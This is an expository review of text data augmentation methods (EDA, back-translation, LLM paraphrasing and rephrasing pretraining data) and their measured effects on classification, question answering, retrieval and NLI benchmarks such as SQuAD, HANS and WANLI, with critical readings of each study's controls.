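Wang and colleagues tested AugGPT against older methods with only ten examples per class and three new texts for each. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent BERT-type model, and averaged ten runs. The table shows accuracy in per cent for film review sentiment (SST-2), question types (TREC) and commands to a voice assistant (SNIPS), and the time needed to make one new text.

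| Added to the training set | SST-2 | TREC | SNIPS | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.3 | 50.8 | 78.1 | |
| EDA | 56.8 | 53.5 | 81.9 | 0.02 |
| Back-translations | 60.1 | 56.5 | 81.2 | 3.4 |
| AugGPT paraphrases | 61.1 | 58.9 | 82.7 | 4.9 |
| More real examples | 65.4 | 74.3 | 88.2 | |

AugGPT beat back-translation on all three datasets, but only by 1.0 to 2.4 points, while the standard deviation between runs of a single method was 3 to 11 points. Real examples beat AugGPT by a much larger margin, particularly on TREC, so labeling a few dozen more questions is the better first step where possible.

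The gains over no augmentation are probably inflated. Without augmentation, accuracy on SST-2 was 52.3%, barely better than guessing, and too little training may be the reason. With 20 examples, batches of eight and eight passes through the data, the model's parameters were updated only 24 times, compared with 80 times when three texts were added per example. The comparison doesn't include training on exact copies of the examples, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the extra updates.

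### What the paraphrases cost

Cegin and colleagues offer the fullest comparison of accuracy with cost. For the same number of texts, back-translation took about 47 minutes and $3, and paraphrasing with a language model took 70 minutes and $5. Replacing or inserting words with BERT was much cheaper than either.

Back-translation gave the highest accuracy among the three older techniques in 26% of cases, compared with 56% for inserting words with BERT. Cegin and colleagues attribute back-translation's lower share to duplicates. Because BERT insertion was most often the best of the three, they compared language model paraphrases mainly with it. With ordinary fine-tuning, the two methods did not differ significantly in about 74% of tests. Paraphrases did better in 22% and insertion in 4%.

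Paraphrasing had the largest advantage over insertion with 5 to 20 original texts per label, where it improved accuracy by 2% to 11% in relative terms. With 30 or more, the improvement was 0.5% to 4%, and insertion outperformed paraphrasing more often than it had with fewer texts. RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier in about 80% of cases, gained least. Cegin and colleagues conclude that language model paraphrases are worth the money only with 5 to 20 texts per label.

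### Hausa and Fongbe

Pretrained models are trained on less text in languages such as Hausa and Fongbe, so augmentation might help more there. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, tested this on two tasks that label every word. Named entity recognition marks dates and the names of people, places and organisations. Part-of-speech tagging marks nouns, verbs and so on. They back-translated sentences through English, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new labelled sentences rather than paraphrase existing ones. In most settings they added about 500 sentences. The table shows the change in F1 for names and in accuracy for parts of speech, both in percentage points.

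| Task | Back-translation | New sentences from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Names, Hausa | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Names, Fongbe | +0.01 | −1.81 |
| Parts of speech, Hausa | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Parts of speech, Fongbe | −0.35 | +0.33 |

The results for Hausa names can't show whether either method helps, because each added only two sentences to a training set of 5,716. Adjovi and colleagues acknowledge this for Gemini, but their table of dataset sizes shows that it also applies to back-translation. They ran each setting only twice, and the effects of back-translation were within or close to the variation between runs. They also trained only the last layer of the model, which limits what any added data could change.

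The one large effect, the loss on Fongbe names, has a plausible cause. In a sample of 50 generated sentences, about 30% had inconsistent labels for where a name begins, and about 60% had missing or wrong tone marks on names. For parts of speech, more than 80% of the labels seemed plausible despite similar spelling errors, since a noun with the wrong tone mark is still a noun. Adjovi and colleagues stress that the same synthetic data hurt one task and helped the other, but they also say that Gemini wrote separate sentences for each task.

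The words of a back-translated sentence don't line up with the original word labels. Adjovi and colleagues moved the labels by position, so the label of the third word went to roughly the third word of the paraphrase. Any change in word order then puts labels on the wrong words, and the problem gets worse the more a paraphrase restructures the sentence. Adjovi and colleagues found such errors in about 15% of the back-translated sentences labelled for names and 10% of those labelled for parts of speech.

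### Depression symptoms in SynSym

Kang and colleagues used back-translation as a baseline for *SynSym*, their method for generating posts that express symptoms of depression. They translated the training posts of three datasets into German and back, added the back-translated posts to the originals, and fine-tuned MentalBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on posts about mental health, on the combined data. The table gives the average F1 over the symptoms and its standard deviation.

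| Training data | PsySym (Reddit) | PRIMATE (long Reddit posts) | D2S (tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.811 ± 0.004 | 0.643 ± 0.031 | 0.603 ± 0.030 |
| With back-translations | 0.817 ± 0.005 | 0.641 ± 0.019 | 0.600 ± 0.034 |
| With SynSym's generated posts | 0.830 ± 0.006 | 0.650 ± 0.016 | 0.614 ± 0.023 |

Back-translation helped on PsySym and hurt on PRIMATE and D2S. Kang and colleagues attribute the losses to wrong labels in PRIMATE, which augmentation copies to new examples, and to distorted figures of speech in D2S. Both explanations are reasonable, but the losses are 0.002 and 0.003, about a tenth of the standard deviation or less, and may be due to chance. The gain on PsySym is only slightly larger than the standard deviation.

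The generated posts did better on all three datasets, but the difference was clear only on PsySym. They had an advantage in quantity, since there were 18,254 of them and each original dataset has about 2,000 posts or fewer. GPT-4o also had descriptions of the symptoms to work from, so its posts could contain knowledge that was missing from the training set and that paraphrases of the existing posts could not supply.

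### Rephrasing pretraining text

Pretraining is probably the largest use of machine paraphrasing today, measured by quantity of text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a pretraining dataset from Nvidia, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which language models wrote 1.9 trillion from existing web documents. Pretraining text has no labels to preserve, but the paraphrases must keep the facts in the original documents.

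Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *Rephrasing the Web*. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to rewrite web pages in several styles, including a Wikipedia style and a question-and-answer format. Pretraining on a mixture of original and rewritten pages was about three times as fast as pretraining on the originals alone. Applying synonym replacement or random deletion to the web text worked considerably worse than rephrasing it.

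Rephrasing is also an alternative to repeating the same text in training. Good text on specialised subjects is scarce, so developers train on it several times, but the model learns less from each repetition. The technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares rephrasing with repetition by testing an early version of the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

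| Training text | Passes through it | Accuracy on SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.39 |
| Ten different rephrased versions | 1 | 28.94 |

In every row of this comparison, the model trains on the same content ten times, a control that many classification studies lack. Rewording the text once brought most of the gain, and using ten different wordings added another 1.6 points. Unlike a pretrained classifier, a model that is still learning a fact may benefit from training on different wordings of it, since it can then rely less on any one phrasing.

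The Kimi team rewrote long documents piece by piece, using the earlier pieces as context, and checked that each new version agreed with its source. They rephrased other large collections of text at most twice.

Mixing rephrased text with the original can speed up training more than replacing the original entirely. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that models trained on rephrased web text alone learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. When the data budget was large, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds original text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast as those trained on ordinary text alone.

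## Augmenting question answering data

In extractive question answering, the label is a span of words in the input passage. A film review labelled "positive" can keep that label after paraphrasing if it still praises the film. But if the answer to a question is "physician" and the paraphrased passage says "doctor", the passage no longer contains the labelled answer. Even if the answer's wording is unchanged, it may have moved, and the program then has to find its new position because the model trains on the positions of the answer's first and last words.

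After rewording the passage, a program can search for the answer again or discard the examples whose answer has disappeared. It can also reword only the question, which leaves the answer in place but may change the question's meaning.

### Finding the answer again

For QANet, Yu and colleagues reworded the passage. They kept each question unchanged, to avoid altering its meaning by accident, and replaced each sentence of the passage with a random choice from its 25 back-translations. The program then looks for the answer in the new version of the sentence that contained it:

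1. Split the first and last words of the original answer into character 2-grams, which are pairs of neighbouring letters.
2. Compare these pairs with those of every word in the new sentence.
3. Take the span whose first and last words match best.
4. If no span scores above a minimum threshold, discard this paraphrase. If all 25 fail, leave the sentence out of the paraphrasing.

Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, used the same method when an exact search for the answer failed. They compared two words by Jaccard similarity, here the proportion of their distinct pairs of adjacent letters that appear in both words. "Gravity" has six pairs and "gravitational" has twelve. They share five, so the score is 5/13, or about 0.38. "Physician" and "doctor" share none and score 0. The method can therefore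 find an answer whose ending has changed, but not one replaced by a synonym. Most paraphrases that pass the threshold probably keep the answer's wording and vary the text around it.

In one passage, every department in a college offers PhD programmes except the Department of Pre-Professional Studies, which is the answer. Back-translation changes this name to the "Department of Preparatory Studies", and the program stores the altered name as the new answer. The new span counts as a perfect match because "Department" and "Studies" are unchanged and the method doesn't compare the words between them.

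The new answer is wrong as a fact about the college, but whether it is right for the new passage depends on the question. If the question is "Which department has no PhD programme?", the new span is the correct answer. This is an equivariance, because the text and the answer changed together. But a question that mentions the Department of Pre-Professional Studies no longer matches the passage, and the example trains the model to treat two different names as one. Yu and colleagues give no error rate for the new answers.

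### What QANet gained

With the best mix of original, French and German data (3:1:1), F1 on SQuAD's development set rose from 82.7 to 83.8 and exact match from 73.6 to 75.1. Yu and colleagues chose this mix on the same development set, which favours it slightly. But the gain does not depend on that choice, because all eight mixes they tried beat the unaugmented model by at least 0.7 points of exact match and 0.4 of F1.

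QANet's gain from back-translation may come partly from longer training. The unaugmented model trained for 150,000 steps, and the models augmented through both pivot languages trained for 340,000. Yu and colleagues do not report an unaugmented model trained for as long. QANet had no pretraining apart from ready-made word vectors, so the new wordings could plausibly have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the extra steps.

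The augmented model reached an F1 of 84.6 on the test set, compared with 81.8 for the best previously published model. The network itself probably accounts for a good part of this lead, since it scored 82.7 on the development set without augmentation.

Yu and colleagues also tested the augmented model on adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. F1 fell to 45.2 when the added sentence resembled the question and to 55.7 when it was a random sentence that people had approved. They write that the model's robustness is probably due to augmentation. The evidence for this is weak, because they didn't test QANet without augmentation on these passages, and another model, the Mnemonic Reader, scored slightly higher, at 46.6 and 56.0. It also isn't obvious why paraphrases should help, since they teach a model that the same content can be worded differently, whereas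 this test requires it to ignore content that doesn't answer the question.

### Six unfamiliar datasets

QANet was trained and tested on the same dataset. Longpre and colleagues tested whether back-translation helps on unfamiliar data in the MRQA 2019 shared task, a competition in question answering across domains. The organisers supplied six training datasets, including SQuAD, and development sets from six other sources, such as biomedical papers and school examinations. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned XLNet-Large, one of the strongest pretrained models of the time.

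They back-translated both questions and passages through German, and used each reworded question or passage with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4. They chose which examples to reword either at random or by favouring, to different degrees, those that their best model had answered badly. The strongest version weighted each example by 1 − F1 + 0.01, so an example answered completely wrong was about a hundred times as likely to be chosen as one answered perfectly. The table gives the F1 for each option, averaged over three combinations of probabilities.

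| Examples chosen for rewording | Six training sources | Six other sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.14 | 68.07 |
| Random | 82.30 | 67.09 |
| Slight preference for hard ones | 81.93 | 66.51 |
| Moderate preference | 82.07 | 67.02 |
| Strong preference | 80.85 | 66.08 |

F1 on the other sources was lower in all twelve augmented settings than without augmentation, with scores from 65.55 to 67.54, even though these were the best settings from a wider search. The twelve comparisons are not independent, since they all use the same unaugmented run, and a lucky result there would make every setting look harmful. The safest conclusion is that back-translation did not help. Favouring hard examples probably hurt performance because some are hard only due to wrong stored answers, and rewording them creates more examples with the same errors.

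Longpre and colleagues suggest that the results differ from QANet's because XLNet had already learned many ways of saying the same thing in pretraining, and because six training datasets provide plenty of variety without paraphrases. They saw small gains with a smaller BERT model, which fits the first explanation. The unfamiliar test data cannot fully explain the difference, because F1 on the training sources hardly improved either.

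Longpre and colleagues did improve results with a much simpler change, which was to keep parts of passages that contain no answer in the training data. Long passages do not fit into the model, so the program cuts them into overlapping segments, and 47.3% of the segments in the training data contain no answer. Developers usually leave these out of training, although the model has to process such segments when it is tested. Longpre and colleagues trained the model to point to a special marker when a segment had no answer. For the smaller version of XLNet, F1 rose from 74.93 to 79.15 on the training sources and from 59.61 to 61.16 on other sources. Their final system used these segments, left out back-translation and came second in the competition.

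In *QAGAN*, Shrivastava and Wang (2022) report a small gain from augmentation on three of the same sources. They back-translated the question and the text around the answer, and discarded an example if the answer had disappeared. This avoids wrongly placed answers but favours answers that translation rarely changes, such as names and numbers. With DistilBERT, exact match rose from 41.0 to 42.4 and F1 from 58.67 to 58.90. The sources were not really new to the model, because its training data included 127 examples from each, along with reworded versions of them. The added data also included texts with replaced words, so back-translation may not account for the whole gain.

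### Rewording the question

Rewording only the question avoids having to find the answer again in a reworded passage. It also addresses models' known sensitivity to how a question is worded. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) describe a model that correctly answered "flattened" when asked what "was happening to" subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe, but answered "growth" when the question said "was going on with" instead.

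Gan and Ng trained a network to paraphrase a question using a suggested word or phrase, such as "inconsistent" for "incompatible". The suggestions came from a large database of paraphrases, and a second model filtered out paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning. Human judges agreed that a paraphrase had the same meaning as the original in 78.1% of their ratings. The 1,062 questions in the first test set are all paraphrases that two judges had accepted.

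For a second, adversarial test set, Gan and Ng rewrote 56 questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. One passage says that episodes of *Doctor Who* "have been televised since 1963" and that filming for HDTV began in 2009. A model correctly answered 2009 when asked what year the series was first shown in HDTV, but answered 1963 when asked since what year it had "been televised in HDTV".

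They then retrained three models on SQuAD with 25,000 extra paraphrased questions, using a different set of paraphrases for each test. Of the three models, only BERT was fully pretrained. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Reworded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paraphrases | BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 88.62 |
| | DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 75.00 |
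| | BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 75.94 |
| Adversarial | BERT | 89.31 | 63.18 | 73.85 |
| | DrQA | 81.02 | 48.94 | 49.86 |
| | BiDAF | 81.55 | 38.30 | 47.49 |

On ordinary paraphrases, retraining recovered 31% of the loss for BERT, 38% for DrQA and 73% for BiDAF. This test favours the method because the same network generated the training and test paraphrases. The adversarial results have a similar problem, since the extra training questions, like the test questions, used words found near wrong answers. The adversarial test also has only 56 questions. After retraining, BERT answered seven more of them correctly by exact match, BiDAF five more and DrQA one more.

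On SQuAD's ordinary development set, F1 fell in every case, by 0.1 to 0.5 points with the first set of paraphrases and by 0.5 to 1.3 with the second. Training on paraphrased questions thus made the models more stable but slightly less accurate on in-distribution data. Noise in the paraphrases may explain some of this drop. If paraphrasing changed the meaning of 22% of the added questions, those questions would make up about 5% of the enlarged training set. The true share may be higher, because Gan and Ng filtered the training data less strictly than the test set.

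### Twenty-five pivot languages on specialist datasets

Labelled questions are expensive in medicine because experts have to write them. In *A Data-centric Framework for Improving Domain-specific Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Bojic, Halim and colleagues (2023) tested question rewording on four biomedical datasets with 765 to 4,000 training questions. They left the passages unchanged because the answer has to be an exact span of the passage. They back-translated every question through 25 pivots, some of them groups of related languages, and for each pivot trained a model on the reworded questions in place of the originals. The table gives exact match scores for the model that marks the answer.

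| Dataset | Test questions | Original questions | Mean of 25 pivots | Best pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 96 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| COVID-QA | 113 | 22.1 | 20.0 | 23.0 |
| cpgQA | 110 | 50.9 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| SleepQA | 500 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 59.4 |

Bojic and colleagues highlight a relative improvement of 40% on BioASQ, which amounts to seven correct answers instead of five. They picked the best pivot by its score on the test set. Scores across pivots had a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3, so if they followed a normal distribution, the best of 25 would reach about 8.0 by chance. The average pivot did worse than the original questions on three of the four datasets, and all 25 pivots did worse on cpgQA, which covers clinical guidelines.

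The choice of pivot mattered more for a second model, the retriever, which has to find the right passage among hundreds or thousands. On SleepQA, it ranked the right passage first for 46.8% of questions after training on the originals, 45.8% with the best pivot, Czech, and 19.6% with the Turkic pivot. The model for marking answers is already given the right passage, so a garbled question does less harm, and it lost 2.2 points with the Turkic pivot.

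These experiments replaced questions rather than adding copies, which is a harsher test. Bojic and colleagues also combined the versions that had helped individually. On SleepQA, this raised exact match from 58.6 to 61.2, but one of those versions contained answers that people had shortened by hand, and exact match with that version alone was already 60.8.

### Paraphrased questions for large language models

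A large language model can generate an answer or choose from a list, so it doesn't need a span in a passage. Its answers can still change with the wording of the question. *Hallucination-R1* examined questions that a model had answered correctly and counted a failure only if the reworded question had the same meaning. Models answered many of these questions incorrectly for at least one of several paraphrases. Larger models did better but still failed. Small error rates add up across paraphrases, so if each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, a model would fail on at least one of five paraphrases for 23% of questions.

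*RoParQ* tests whether fine-tuning can reduce this problem in multiple-choice questions. Each question has three wordings, the original and one paraphrase each by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the benchmark takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings. If s is the average of these standard deviations, the consistency score is

−log₂ s,

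so one extra point means that the average variation has halved. The table shows accuracy and consistency before and after fine-tuning on paraphrased questions.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | Consistency | Mathematics: accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.781 → 0.798 | 2.186 → 2.629 | 0.738 → 0.685 | 1.924 → 2.316 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.697 → 0.735 | 2.663 → 2.854 | 0.344 → 0.405 | 2.728 → 2.617 |
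| Qwen3, 4B | 0.802 → 0.821 | 2.848 → 2.920 | 0.942 → 0.951 | 4.489 → 4.856 |

Consistency rose in five of the six cases. For Llama on general knowledge, the average standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.16. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Before fine-tuning, Mistral was more consistent than Llama on mathematics but less than half as accurate.

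The gains may not come entirely from the paraphrases. The fine-tuned models also received a new prompt to restate the question and check that the same option was still correct. *RoParQ* does not report results for the original models with this prompt, or for models fine-tuned on the same questions without paraphrases.

### Paraphrased questions for retrieval

Many question answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a collection of documents and then gives the results to a language model. The wording of a question can make the search fail before the language model receives any documents. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested retrievers that turn questions and documents into vectors and look for the closest match. On MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches, replacing words with synonyms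 lowered ranking quality by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing lowered it by 13% to 20%. On HotpotQA, paraphrasing lowered it by only about 3%. Li and colleagues suggest that query length is part of the reason, because a single changed word matters more in a short query, and queries average 6.0 words in MS MARCO but 17.6 in HotpotQA.

Rewording a question can also make the answers less accurate. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), the accuracy of one system built on Llama 3.1 fell from 27.6% to 14.5% when people reworded the SQuAD questions. *Out of Style* (2025) also found that many language models were less accurate on rewritten questions.

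One of the clearer successes of augmentation comes from retrievers that search for pages of documents, such as financial reports. *REAL-MM-RAG* (2025) used a language model to rephrase half of the training queries, then fine-tuned two retrievers for one pass through the data. On strongly rephrased test queries, the ranking score (on a scale from 0 to 100) rose by 11.1 points on average, while results on ordinary queries stayed about the same. Extra training alone would probably have changed both. Unlike Gan and Ng's experiment, the study used different language models to rephrase the training and test queries, so the retrievers did not simply learn one model's way of rephrasing.

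Training on different questions about a document may help more with unfamiliar data than training on rewordings of one question. In *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval*, Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write training queries for 8,000 MS MARCO documents. One prompt asked for paraphrases, the other for queries that differed in content and form. They tested the trained retrievers on four other datasets, whose questions require information from several places. The table gives the average ranking score for Contriever, a retriever based on BERT.

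| Queries per document | Paraphrases | Different queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.83 | 51.81 |
| 5 | 51.60 | 54.41 |

Adding four more paraphrases per document brought no gain, while adding four more different queries raised the score by 2.6 points. With five queries per document, different queries also gave better results on average for two other retrievers. However, Contriever did better with paraphrases on 2WikiMultihopQA (66.34 against 63.21), which Feng and colleagues attribute to the simpler questions in that dataset. The "paraphrases" were also loose. For a document about a method of community planning, they include one query about job opportunities and another about children's readiness for school. Strict paraphrases would have added even less variety.

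## Augmenting natural language inference data

An NLI label describes how two sentences are related, so an edit to either one can make the label wrong, even if the edited sentence is fluent and close to the original in meaning. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines the labels strictly. If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true and a contradicted one must be false, while a neutral one could be either.

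### Which edits keep the label

Call one sentence stronger than another if it entails the other but not the reverse. If a premise P entails a hypothesis H, the premise can become stronger (P′) and the hypothesis weaker (H′) without breaking the entailment:

P′ ⇒ P ⇒ H ⇒ H′.

Weakening the premise or strengthening the hypothesis can break an entailment. "A dog chased the boy" entails "An animal chased the boy", so replacing "dog" with "animal" weakens the sentence. This replacement is safe in the hypothesis but risky in the premise. Negation reverses the effect. "No animal chased the boy" is stronger than "No dog chased the boy", so the replacement is safe in the premise but risky in the hypothesis. If the pair is a contradiction, strengthening either sentence is safe, but weakening either is risky.

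The table applies four edits to four invented pairs and gives the correct label afterwards. The swap exchanges "dog" and "boy" in the hypothesis.

| Premise / hypothesis | Original label | "Animal" in premise | "Animal" in hypothesis | Swap | Deletion of one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small dog chased the boy. / A dog chased the boy. | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment | Neutral | "small" in premise: entailment |
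| No dog chased the boy. / No small dog chased the boy. | Entailment | Entailment | Neutral | Neutral | "No" in hypothesis: contradiction |
| No dog chased the boy. / A dog chased the boy. | Contradiction | Contradiction | Neutral | Neutral | "No" in premise: entailment |
| A dog chased the boy. / A small dog chased the boy. | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | "small" in hypothesis: entailment |

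Nine of the 16 edits change the correct label, but EDA would keep the old label for all 16. These edits were chosen to show the problem, and most random edits do a different kind of damage. A random swap in "A dog chased the boy" can pick any of ten pairs of words. One swap reverses who chased whom, and another exchanges "a" and "the", which hardly matters. The other eight produce scrambled sentences like "A chased dog the boy", for which no label is clearly right.

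### Two shortcuts and the HANS test set

Crowdsourced NLI data contain patterns that let a model find the right label without comparing the two sentences. Workers who must write many hypotheses quickly tend to reuse the same tricks. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs from several genres. Guessing among the three labels would be right about a third of the time.

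Negation is one of the clues, because adding "not" to a sentence is an easy way to contradict it. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) examined a third of SNLI's training set and found that 93% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. So were 84% of those containing "sleeping", since people in photo captions are usually doing something.

Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is a clue to entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Of these, 2,158 were labelled entailment and only 261 had another label. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model can label these pairs correctly from the negation alone and still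 rely on overlap elsewhere. That leaves only 128 pairs, or about 0.03% of the training set, as evidence against the overlap shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for three versions of the overlap shortcut, each a special case of the one before.

| Shortcut: a premise entails... | Pair that the shortcut gets wrong |
|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
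| any unbroken sequence of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

HANS has 30,000 pairs made from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. The set has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral are hard to tell apart in such pairs. Strictly speaking, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, but many readers would take it to suggest that the actor didn't.

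After fine-tuning, BERT was 84% accurate on MNLI, but it labelled most HANS pairs as entailment. It was never right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise. People also find HANS harder than MNLI; crowd workers were 76% accurate on it and linguists 97%. However, the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were probably not using the shortcut.

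Adding 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to the training data largely fixed the problem, but a model could achieve this by memorising the templates. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT did well on some of the missing types but failed completely on others. It got 0% on entailed passives, probably because the added data still included many passives that were not entailed.

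### Swapping subject and object

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried a much smaller intervention that did not use the HANS templates. They considered two explanations for BERT's failure:

- **Missed connection.** BERT already represents who did what to whom, but MNLI has too few examples showing that this matters for inference. A few examples of one construction should then help with others too.
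- **Representational inadequacy.** BERT's pretraining did not give it the necessary grammatical information. It would then need many examples of each construction, and learning one would do little for the rest.

Their best method took a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and used it as a new premise. The new hypothesis was the same sentence with subject and object swapped, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and the pair was labeled neutral. The program did not check whether the results made sense, so it also produced "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some of the neutral labels were wrong, since if the buyer met the seller, the seller presumably met the buyer.

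They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each set. The table gives average accuracy as a proportion. All rows except the first are from HANS.

| Test pairs | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Lexical overlap, not entailed | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| – subject and object exchanged | 0.19 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
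| – relative clauses | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| – passives | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Subsequence, not entailed | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Constituent, not entailed | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Adding only 405 pairs can have such a large effect because MNLI itself has only 261 counterexamples, so the addition raises the total to 666.

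The improvement on relative clauses is the best evidence for a missed connection, because the added pairs were not designed to teach relative clauses. After training with 1,215 added pairs, BERT usually classified examples such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" correctly as not entailing "The banker called the tourists". Accuracy on entailed pairs with relative clauses fell only from 0.99 to 0.89, so BERT was not labelling every pair as non-entailment.

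However, part of the overall gain comes from rejecting more pairs. Averaged over entailed and non-entailed pairs, accuracy on lexical overlap rose from 0.62 to 0.75, a much smaller gain than the rise from 0.28 to 0.73 on non-entailed pairs alone. Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose only from 0.57 to 0.62.

Performance on passives got worse on balance, as accuracy rose from 0.01 to 0.13 on non-entailed passives but fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on entailed ones. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT's representation of passives may be inadequate. The added pairs may also have misled the model, because exchanging two nouns breaks the entailment in those pairs but preserves it when a passive sentence is made active. For example, "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors".

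The other edits helped less. Turning sentences into passives raised accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs to 0.54 at most, and did not help with the passives in HANS. Accuracy reached only 0.44 when subject and object were exchanged but the original MNLI premise was kept, perhaps because that premise often shares fewer words with the new hypothesis. As a control, Min and colleagues shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label. Accuracy was then between 0.19 and 0.35, no real improvement on the baseline of 0.28.

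This method changes the relation between the sentences in a known way and assigns a label to match, whereas synonym replacement, EDA and back-translation keep the original label. EDA's random swap could also turn "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". But if the original pair was an entailment, EDA would keep that label, and training on the new pair would teach the model to ignore who does what to whom. The same edit can therefore weaken or strengthen a shortcut, depending on the label. The drawback of relabelling is that someone has to know the shortcut first and find an edit whose effect on the label is predictable.

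### Pairs written by language models

Language models can write a wider range of pairs than a rule that exchanges two nouns, but the labels are less certain. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, divided the work between GPT-3 and people:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and picked the quarter of the examples on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training.
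2. For each of these, they found four similar examples with the same label and had GPT-3 write new pairs in the same pattern.
3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most.
4. Two crowd workers labelled each remaining pair and could revise or discard it.

For instance, given a pair about a 5 percent chance of a part being free of defects, GPT-3 produced the entailment pair "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied". The final dataset, WANLI, has 107,885 pairs. Only 15% of them are contradictions, although the patterns given to GPT-3 were balanced, so human labelling was necessary.

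Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, replaced the human check with a model. GPT-3 rewrote one phrase of an SNLI premise to give the pair a chosen new label l′. A filter removed edits that relied on negation words or made the two sentences share too many words. A strong NLI model then scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new label,

p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H),

and the program kept edits with a large increase. Crowd workers agreed with the intended label for 83% of a sample, about the same as for edits written by people.

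*CORE*, by Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), searches a large text collection for passages that might reverse the label, then gives GPT-3 words from those passages to use in its edit. The table shows these methods' accuracy on HANS in per cent.

| Model | Original training data | Change | HANS, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | WANLI instead | 78.1 → 89.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | WANLI added | 78.1 → 82.0 |
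| RoBERTa-large | 100,000 SNLI pairs | DISCO edits added | 65.8 → 70.1 |
| DeBERTa-base | MNLI | GPT-3 edits without a search added | 68.2 → 64.4 |
| DeBERTa-base | MNLI | CORE edits added | 68.2 → 72.6 |

Training on WANLI alone worked better than adding it to MNLI, although WANLI is only about a quarter of MNLI's size. Liu and colleagues think that MNLI has too many easy examples. Models trained on WANLI alone also scored higher than those trained on MNLI on seven other outside test sets. On ANLI, for which workers wrote pairs to fool existing models, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 41.1%. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to GPT-3's writing, the selection of difficult examples or the new human labels, because testing each part separately would have cost too much.

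The two sets of edits for DeBERTa show that variety matters. Without search results, GPT-3 often just added a negation, turning "My taxes are $135" into "My taxes are not $135", and did so about twice as often as CORE. Such edits usually have the right label, but they strengthen the association between "not" and contradiction. By contrast, CORE improved accuracy on HANS even though about 40% of its manually checked labels were wrong. Human edits that change the labels of SNLI pairs also have a mixed record. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) is one negative result.

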